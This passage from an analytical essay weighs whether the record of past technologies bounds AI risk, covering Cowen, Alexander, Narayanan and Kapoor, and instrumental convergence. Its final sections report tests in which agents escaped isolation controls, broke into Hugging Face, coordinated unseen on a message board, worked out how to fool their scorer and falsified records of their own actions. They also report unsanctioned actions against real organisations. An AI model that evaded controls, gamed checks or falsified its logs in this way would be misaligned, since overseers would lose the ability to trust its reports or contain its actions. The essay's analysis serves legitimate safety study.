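Anyone who wants to benefit from past cases also has to accept some risk that they will be misleading. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that, for many common kinds of trial, outside data can't make a trial better at detecting an effective drug if the trial must keep strictly to its limit on false positives.

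### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

The economist Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, called for "radical agnosticism" about whether AI will destroy humanity. He wrote that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects, just as nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would change. He considered every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction, and thought that elaborate arguments only create an illusion of foresight. He also thought that such arguments favour pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society might cope. He did not expect the change to be painless, and mentioned the Wars of Religion in connection with the printing press, though he would still choose to have the press. He supported AI safety work and had funded some of it.

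Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, defines the fallacy as arguing that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and that would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considered three. Cowen might have meant that inventions have a very low base rate of killing everyone. But a critic could instead cite early human species, which more intelligent successors replaced, and Cowen gave no reason to prefer the comparison with inventions. He might have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But the outcomes need not be equally likely, and inventing more peaceful reasons for aliens to visit Earth would not make us any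 safer. Or he might have meant that we should treat an unproven danger as having zero probability. Alexander compared this to the early days of Covid, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

The discount model supports Alexander's main point. If we have no idea whether the past applies to AI, the past gets a weight of 0 and everyone keeps their prior. Cowen can then call extinction a distant possibility only if his prior was already low. His reason for a low prior is that every specific scenario is unlikely. But extinction includes every way AI could kill everyone, and many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk.

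Cowen's argument makes more sense if he means that history deserves full weight and detailed arguments about AI deserve very little. That position is consistent and amounts to taking the outside view, but it requires AI to be exchangeable with his examples. Cowen also says that most people alive have never experienced technological change as radical as this, so he can't draw on the many smaller inventions of recent decades. His main examples are printing, fossil fuels and fire. Surviving those three lowers the Jeffreys estimate only to 12.5 per cent, although someone who starts firmly at 1 per cent would end at about 0.8 per cent.

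Alexander's reply also has a weakness. He says that people who are totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and his example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" But someone who is totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little can't give each outcome 50 per cent, because the total would be 150 per cent. The right figure depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and counting a hundred outcomes went wrong for the same reason. Alexander's own estimate of 33 per cent doesn't depend on this rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question for a long time.

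A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the simpler objection that not knowing a technology's long-term effects doesn't refute a specific technical warning. Engineers can predict that a certain design of nuclear reactor might melt down, even if nobody can predict how nuclear power will change society.

Cowen also made an argument that Alexander did not answer. Cowen thought the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so people would face radical uncertainty with or without AI and might as well have its benefits. This could be a good reason to continue even if AI were quite risky. But the argument depends on comparing the dangers of going ahead with those of holding back, and radical agnosticism gives us no way to do that.

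### Can "AI is different" be wrong?

In 2026 a blogger published *But AI is Different*, an unnamed friend's essay criticising people who disregard history. The friend argues that no evidence could count against these people's central premise. When told that humans have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human. When told that a shortage of computing power limits AI research, they answer that a more advanced system would get around it.

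According to the essay, people protect the premise by excluding superintelligence from every reference class, treating intelligence as a solution to any obstacle, and describing the future system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the argument requires. The writer points out that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, and expects armchair predictions about an unprecedented system to do worse.

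According to the essay, the premise that AI is different explains why well-informed people's risk estimates range so widely, from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The same two figures appear in the bottom row of the table, where both people have discarded the past and have only their priors left. The essay is partly right, because people who discard history can't use it to settle their differences. But the belief that AI is different did not produce the 50 per cent estimate, which was that person's prior from the start.

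One reply came from Luci, a commenter who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent and admitted having a stake in the question. Luci argued that the objection applies both ways. If people can't justify taking AI out of a reference class, they can't justify putting it into one either. That leaves wide uncertainty, which Luci thought called for caution because so much is at stake. The point about reference classes is a good one, but whether caution follows also depends on its downsides.

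Another reader thought that history is a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all mental work. Electricity and television did not do so, but there was never a clear way they could have. AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so. The reader thought this mattered more than the record, but admitted that this kind of reasoning can easily go wrong in either direction.

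The essay contains evidence against its own claim that the premise can't be tested. It cites the fact that no company fires its programmers to buy more computing power as evidence that AI is not yet improving itself. If this counts against self-improvement, then companies firing programmers for that reason would count in favour of it, so the premise can be tested.

"AI is different" is too vague to test, but a more specific claim can be tested if its proponents state which chance would change, by what mechanism, and what observation would count against the claim. For example, some may claim that AI spreads too quickly for people to notice harm in time, which would raise u, the chance of noticing too late. The mechanism is that millions of people could be using a system before researchers had traced the first injuries to it. The claim would be weakened if researchers regularly traced such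 harms while a system still had few users. No observation could count against the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system will always find a way, because whenever a system failed, someone could say that it was not intelligent enough.

Tests on today's systems may not apply to future ones, but people who make this objection should say what will change and how we would recognise it. If the mechanism does appear, it is direct evidence of danger, like faulty brakes in a car. We would then have a reason to do more than give past inventions less weight, and the evidence could justify an estimate higher than the one we started with.

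## Tools, generality and speed of diffusion

The simplest reason to class AI with looms and dynamos is that it does nothing until somebody uses it. A language model on its own is a large file. Before it can change what happens in a hospital, a company has to build a product around it, the hospital has to buy the product, and the staff have to work differently. People can refuse, delay or set conditions at each step, as they could with electricity. If AI can do harm only through these steps, the record of earlier tools is good evidence about it and deserves a high discount weight.

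Events so far fit this view fairly well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Thompson (2026) wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that US unemployment was still under 5 per cent three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who says there is still no job from 2022 that AI can do from start to finish.

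### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the route from laboratory to society into invention, which produces new methods; innovation, which turns methods into products; and diffusion, which spreads the products through society. Narayanan's slides of the same title split diffusion in two and give each stage its own speed limits.

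| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of whether a product helps its users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

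Narayanan and Kapoor put the least weight on the limits to invention. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and may be neglecting something equally good now, but Narayanan and Kapoor intend their argument to hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

Innovation is slower because a method that does well in a test may do badly at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. Practice is also harder to get outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player after a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving yields better data, but they needed more than two decades because they could not put a car that drove badly on the roads a million times.

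Caution slows adoption, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques.

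The case for safety is that people can control a system from outside it. A bank can use a program safely without trusting its judgement by logging what it does, limiting it to the files it needs, making its actions reversible, and requiring a person to approve large payments. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Organisations also extend trust in steps. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Extending trust in this way relies on a system's early behaviour being representative of its later behaviour, which is doubtful for AI that pursues its own goals.

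The market helps reduce some dangers. Waymo, the most cautious of the four self-driving companies that Narayanan and Kapoor compare, now leads the field, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. Four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that cars are a favourable case, because crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. By contrast, researchers still dispute which harms social media algorithms caused, and regulators have been slow to act. The chance of noticing too late, u, is therefore much higher for social media than for cars. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

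Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide, published in September 2025 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reduces the thesis to a causal claim. AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, after a long chain of other steps, and many of the limits on it are external, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They think this is almost a tautology. They also say that the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. Many readers agree that jobs will change slowly but still worry about disasters.

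Narayanan and Kapoor use history to predict how quickly AI will spread and how people might control it. They don't derive a probability of catastrophe from humanity's survival of past inventions. They write that AI risk has no useful reference class, so estimates of it are personal judgements. Supporters of the reassuring argument therefore can't take a base rate for catastrophe from this work.

### Few technologies are this general

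In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined **general-purpose technologies** as those that spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and make further inventions worthwhile in the industries that use them. The dynamo qualifies because cheap electricity led to factory motors, refrigerators and radio, whereas the light bulb stopped raising productivity once everyone had one.

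In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar identify only 24 general-purpose technologies in all of history. Their list starts with the domestication of plants and includes writing, bronze, printing, the steam engine and the internet. Some entries, such as mass production, are ways of organising work, and the last, nanotechnology, was a forecast. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) treats AI as a large technical system rather than a general-purpose technology, more like a railway network, whose parts have to develop together.

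If AI belongs on the list, its reference class is small. Freitas-Groff's formula, applied to 23 survivals, gives a risk of 1 in 48, or 2.1 per cent, for the next general-purpose technology. That is four times the estimate from his 91 single inventions, and it depends just as heavily on the prior. The class is also mixed, since the wheel and lean production have little in common that bears on extinction.

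The more general a technology is, the more surprises it is likely to produce, both harmful and beneficial. Suppose each use of a technology independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a harmful surprise that assessors miss. A product with ten uses then has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one, and a product with 1,000 uses has a 63 per cent chance. The chance of a harmful surprise, s, rises even though no single use is more dangerous. The same calculation applies to beneficial surprises. Engineers built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, mainly so that laboratories could share computers, but its users also began sending each other messages. The internal combustion engine gave people motor ambulances but also exposed them to lead from petrol.

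Anyone worried about catastrophe should still count generality against AI, because a thousand pleasant surprises would not make up for a fatal one.

AI has already produced some surprises. According to the guide in AI as Normal Technology, few observers expected so many people to take up AI companions, or flattering chatbots to feed some users' delusions. Many people had predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but according to the guide this has not materialised. The same products led to both unexpected harms and false alarms within about three years.

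A general technology can also fail in many places at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different diagnostic model, and each model has an independent 2 per cent chance of developing a dangerous fault in a given year. On average, two hospitals a year have a faulty model. There is an 87 per cent chance that at least one does, and the others can learn from it. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still two a year, but no hospital has a fault in 98 years out of 100, and every hospital has it in the other two. A long record without faults is therefore weaker evidence of safety when everyone depends on one system.

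Narayanan and Kapoor share this worry. They argue against confining powerful AI to a few companies by pointing to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread easily because so many people ran Microsoft Windows. Prospect gives a milder example. For roughly 24 hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered most queries by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The fault reached all users at the same time, but so did the repair, whereas the cars that ran on leaded petrol could not all have been fixed in a day.

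### How long technologies take to spread

An **adoption lag** is the time between the invention of a technology and its arrival in a particular country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated the lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years. Lags varied widely between technologies and between countries, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

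A new technology can take decades to raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the electrification of factories, an example they take from the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a set of overhead shafts, and the machines stood wherever a belt could reach them. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt the factory around the flow of production, with motors on individual machines, and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity.

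When a technology spread slowly, people had time to discover its effects while relatively few were using it. They did not always use that time well, as the history of smoking shows.

### Who uses AI so far

AI has spread much faster than that when measured by individual use. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of American adults who used generative AI outside work rose from 36 per cent in August 2024 to 50 per cent in November 2025. The share of workers who used it at work rose from 33 to 41 per cent.

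The figures for firms are lower. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A government paper covered by TechInformed puts the share at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Older figures from the Census survey are not comparable because the bureau widened its question in November 2025. The survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now covers any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

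Much of the gap between people and firms comes from how the surveys count, since a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 per cent of workers. Staff also bring in chatbots on their own initiative. In a survey of small-business workers reported in MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19 per cent said employees trying out tools had mostly driven adoption at their workplace, and 11 per cent said the organisation had.

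A US National Bureau of Economic Research survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries found a higher figure still, according to @IT's Japanese article *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026). About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, and in the United States 78 per cent did. But the executives themselves used it for an average of about an hour and a half a week, 28 per cent never used it, and 89 per cent of firms reported no effect on productivity over three years.

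That suggests many people use AI, but not for much of their time. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about an earlier survey, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a tracker in which daily use at work rose only from 12.1 to 12.6 per cent of working-age adults in the following year. More recent figures for work use are higher, but they count everyone who uses AI at work, not just daily users.

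Agents have spread less than chatbots. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI and 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of AI users had agentic tools. These owners are not typical of small-business owners. In the MH&L survey, 6 per cent of workers who used AI automated workflows with minimal human involvement. The public has therefore learned about AI's everyday harms mostly from chatbots, and those lessons may be a poor guide to systems that act unsupervised.

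### How exposure grows before a repair

The effect of speed on correction is easy to work out. Call the number of people using a technology its exposure. Suppose exposure doubles every d years and correction takes T years from the first harm. By the time of the repair, exposure has grown by a factor of

2^(T / d)

If a fault takes five years to correct and the number of people exposed to it doubles every five years, twice as many people are exposed by the time it is fixed. If that number doubles every six months, it doubles ten times before the fix, so a fault that first appeared among 1,000 users would affect about a million.

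| Exposure doubles every | Growth if correction takes 5 years | Growth if correction takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 32 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1,024 times | 4 times |

Only the ratio of T to d matters. A technology that spreads ten times as fast is no harder to correct if people also notice and repair its faults ten times as fast.

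The adoption figures give some idea of d for AI. The Federal Reserve's numbers imply that private use was doubling about every two and a half years and use at work about every four. Firms adopted AI faster for a while. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, a doubling time of about 16 months. All of these doubling times are much longer than six months. Once half of all adults use a technology, its exposure can double only once more.

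But the doubling model is too slow for new versions of existing products. When a company updates a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use, exposure can jump in a day. AI as Normal Technology replies that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people may have access to a feature without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. This reply works well for productivity but less well for harm, because 1 per cent of several hundred million people is still several million, far more than take part in any drug trial.

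The developer can also withdraw an update in a day if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that define it). So for a hosted product, T is mostly the time people take to notice a problem. People would notice within hours if a chatbot insulted everybody. If a chatbot slowly made its users lonelier, researchers might need as many years to establish this as they would for any other product, and hundreds of millions of people would be using it in the meantime.

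### Attackers need not wait

The arguments so far concern harm to people who adopt a technology, or whose employers do. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson considered whether the normal-technology view also holds for harm from people who use AI to attack others. He called the essay that introduced the view one of the wisest things he had read about AI. He agreed that it is normal for a technology to start an arms race, such as that between locks and lockpicks, which settles down without destroying the world. But he doubted that AI would follow this pattern, writing that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

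Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They said he accepted their view of the labour market but was far more pessimistic than they were about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought the danger justified extraordinary government action. They granted that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse, they said, depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares, and had never depended on slow diffusion.

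Given this distinction, slow adoption is no reason to discount one large class of dangers, and it may even be a disadvantage. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt AI, the product can't harm its patients during that time, but if criminals adopted AI last month, the hospital's defences will also be outdated throughout.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Their main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their operating systems and got better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict computers. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders know their own systems better than attackers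 do. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to have similar help with AI. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands would be costly and fragile. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore have to keep getting tighter. The essay notes that the US government once treated encryption software as an export-controlled weapon before giving up. The essay accepts that a short delay could still give defenders time to prepare.

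They acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal, resilience. For a while after the internet arrived, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Resilience also needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US government has not been good at.

The history of computer security supports relying on resilience when the first attacks are survivable. Worms did billions of dollars' worth of damage, but their victims cleaned up their machines and installed better software. An engineered pandemic would be much harder to recover from. For biology, the argument depends on attacks failing before they cause harm, because materials, equipment and practical skill are hard to obtain. Those obstacles may well be enough, but recovery from computer worms is little evidence that they are.

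### What the critics say about speed

In his reply to the original essay, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander thinks the essay looks at the most cautious adopters when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Shortly before he wrote, an update had led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse. Its owners took it down but soon restored it, and millions of people went back to asking it questions.

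Alexander also argues that language models bypass institutions. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to adopt a sepsis tool, while a doctor can open ChatGPT on a phone. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology instead cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Clinical decisions are a wider category than second opinions, which may explain part of the difference. Even the lower figure describes a use that most hospitals never formally approved, so it supports Alexander's claim that language models bypass institutions, though not his view of how much doctors depend on them.

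According to Alexander, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If so, average adoption would be the wrong statistic, because a country where 21 per cent of firms use AI could still have an army that relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not answer the point about armed forces. On AI companies, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to increase gradually, whereas Alexander expects it to overwhelm the other speed limits.

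Alexander disputes one of those limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may only show how inefficiently the software learned. That seems right about training. But regulators and passengers would still want proof that the car is safe, and measuring the rate of rare accidents takes many miles of driving, however quickly the software learned.

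*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on a discussion forum, accepts most of the argument that AI will spread slowly but denies that this matters. The essay argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology rather than the technology itself, so AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still change human life more than electricity did. In its view, earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools to think and act with, whereas AI does some of the thinking. It also warns that people judge the largest possible change by the largest they have seen.

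The point about institutions is sound. It shows that "normal" has been used for two claims, that AI spreads at an ordinary pace and that its worst effect will be of an ordinary size, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. The warning about rivers proves less, because it applies to every prediction from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that established patterns should hold unless there is specific evidence against them.

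Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, working in teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, people should find AI easier to control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with the example of chess, where teams of humans and computers beat computers alone until about 2013, after which the human partner became useless. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute projection that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it had personal information about them. The debates don't test the prediction about persuasion, because changing one's mind in a debate isn't acting against one's own interests. The forecasting prediction could fail within a year, which makes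 it more useful than most claims on either side.

### Which parts of the tool record survive

The record of past tools applies best to harm that grows as organisations adopt AI in their ordinary work, such as unsafe products, lost jobs and bad automated decisions. As with earlier tools, firms adopt the technology gradually, the harm accumulates at about the same pace, and regulators respond. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the dangerous early decades of steamboats, mines and meatpacking as precedents for safety regulation, but many people died before regulators caught up.

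The old adoption lags deserve much less weight for products that individuals use directly. Half of American adults already use generative AI, and an update can reach its users in a day. The historical record is still relevant to how long people take to trace a subtle harm to its cause, which was decades for tobacco and asbestos. Faster repairs don't shorten that time unless researchers can see how people use the products and what happens to their users.

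The history of weapons and security, including the years when attackers were ahead, is the relevant precedent for deliberate attacks. Someone who cites the slow electrification of factories as an argument against the risk of an engineered pandemic is using the wrong reference class, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the two arguments are separate.

Applying the record of tools to agentic AI also depends on people keeping control of the technology from outside. A factory owner could lock the door and cut the power, and the machines could not prevent it. Systems that plan their own steps may get around such barriers while trying to finish a task, and the history of looms and dynamos includes no such cases.

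## Goal-directedness

Causing lung disease doesn't help asbestos resist fire, and destroying ozone doesn't help chlorofluorocarbons cool a refrigerator. Both harms were side effects, and they would have been the same even if they had helped the products work.

An agent can also do harm through a **selected action**. To finish a task, it considers or tries many actions and keeps those that seem to bring it closer to the goal. If one of those actions is harmful in a way the agent's makers never thought of, the harm is a technological surprise, even though the agent took the action because it looked useful.

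Goal-directedness matters most when someone puts up a barrier. A mask that keeps out asbestos fibres continues to work because the fibres don't adapt to it. A goal-directed system that fails at one route tries another, so a barrier holds only if it blocks every route the system can find. The system doesn't need wishes or feelings to do this, since a chess program selects its moves in the same way.

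Animals and companies also select actions to achieve goals, so this behavior is new only among tools. The record of past tools still applies as well as it ever did to AI agents' ordinary side effects, such as their electricity use.

### How a search changes the odds

The case for extra danger has three premises:

1. Agents search for actions that serve a goal and take those that seem to work.
2. Some of the actions that work are harmful ones nobody foresaw.
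3. Harmful actions are more likely to work than harmless ones.

Therefore agents will produce harmful surprises more often than technologies whose surprises are all side effects.

The first premise is close to a description of a coding agent, and the second is hard to deny. The third does most of the work, because without it a search is no more likely to pick a harmful action than chance is. If an agent picks at random among the actions that work, then

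chance of picking a harmful action = share of all actions that are harmful × (chance that a harmful action works / chance that any action works)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that there are 1,000 unforeseen ways to attempt a task, of which ten are harmful and 40 work, and that an agent picks at random from those that work. If harmful ways are no more likely to work than others, the agent picks a harmful one 1 per cent of the time. If all ten harmful ways work, it picks one 25 per cent of the time.

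There are reasons to expect either result. Fraud is illegal largely because it is profitable, and many shortcuts still work only because most people are too decent or too frightened to use them. An agent without those scruples or fears could use them. But most harmful actions are useless. For example, deleting a hospital's patient records would not help an agent fix a bug in the hospital's website.

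Harm is most likely when a task can't be done properly. If the 30 harmless actions that worked stop working, every action that still works is harmful, and the agent can avoid harm only by giving up.

### Instrumental convergence

A more ambitious defence of the third premise is the argument that it holds for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, an idea called **instrumental convergence**. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement among these shared goals, along with self-preservation and keeping one's present goals, since a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Acquiring resources is another, because money and computing power help with nearly everything. An agent that wanted resources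 badly enough would come into conflict with the people using them, even if it had nothing against those people.

The mathematical versions of this idea deal with an agent whose goals nobody knows. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a "random agent" values outcomes at random and then does whatever best serves those values. Suppose such an agent must choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a second door that leads to a choice of three. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it takes the second door 75 per cent of the time. If the second door led to a choice of 99 outcomes, the agent would take it 99 per cent of the time. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in simplified worlds with certain symmetries, most ways of scoring outcomes make it best to keep more options open.

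But keeping options open is very different from taking power. A student who chooses a broad degree, for example, keeps her options open without disadvantaging anyone. The numbers also depend on how we divide up the outcomes, because splitting the first door's single outcome into three similar ones would make the doors equally attractive.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found a bias towards preserving one's own desires and another towards choices that leave more choices for later. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of convergence, describes these results as biases and not guarantees. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Gallow also argued that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what those agents are like and want. The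 philosopher David Thorstad reached a similar verdict on the theorems in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* extends Gallow's point to how AI systems are built. Some arguments for power-seeking assume that training gives a system the wrong goals. Whether this happens in language models is a technical question that theorems about random agents cannot settle. Those theorems treat a system's goals as completely unknown, but engineers know at least that they trained a language model on human writing and rewarded it for following instructions.

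These criticisms don't rule out a weaker claim. An agent with a particular goal will often have some use for information, access and help, and it may look for them in places its makers did not intend. That could cause a serious accident, but it doesn't establish that agents in general will try to take over.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

The theorems concern perfect maximisers, and no real system is one. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of behaviour. A thermostat is at the low end. A more capable one might also open and close the windows. A system at the high end would take every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, even if that meant building a mining empire. Only systems near the high end would try to control everything.

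Grace calls systems "weak pseudo-agents" if they make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It would work well in the house it was built for, but nobody should expect it to find strange new ways to tidy or to make itself more single-minded.

Grace also doubted that the market would push developers to build the most goal-directed systems possible. Customers want to hand over an objective without planning every step, which favours goal-directed systems. But if strong maximisers tend to do things their owners dislike, customers have a reason to choose weaker ones. Employers often prefer someone who reliably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unexpected ways. She conceded that the market would probably still lead to more agency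 than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people who neither build nor buy the systems.

Another argument is that a system with inconsistent preferences will notice and repair them until it becomes a true maximiser. Grace gave a counterexample in which a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it then decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences still run in a circle. She thought such failed repairs were probably rarer than successful ones, but they show that the pressure to become consistent is finite, and someone would have to measure its strength.

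In 2022 Grace guessed that machine learning mostly produced something like the rule-following robot. She stressed that the concern was future systems. Two sets of tests in July 2026 gave some evidence about those systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got around the controls separating them from the internet during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model.

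For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how a group of OpenAI's agents had behaved. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat and came across one another in the process.

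About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they recognised it was outside their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. An action therefore needs only to look useful to an agent for the agent to take it, so an agent's mistakes can cause harm that does not even serve its goal.

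METR's account also gives a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks settled on the same intermediate aim, a general way to fool the scorer, and some risked their own success by running experiments to gain information for the others. But the agents all wanted a pass from what they took to be the same scorer, so their goals were far from random, and METR did not describe them as seeking resources beyond what the tests seemed to require.

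The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Side effects can stay hidden for decades, as those of asbestos did, but nothing selects them for being hard to see. If agents choose actions partly because a checker will miss them, goal-directedness raises both s, the chance of a harmful surprise, and u, the chance that people notice the harm too late.

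The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their data omitted some of the activity. One investigator, writing in her personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

### The British runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident two weeks later. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents solve a security challenge in them. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

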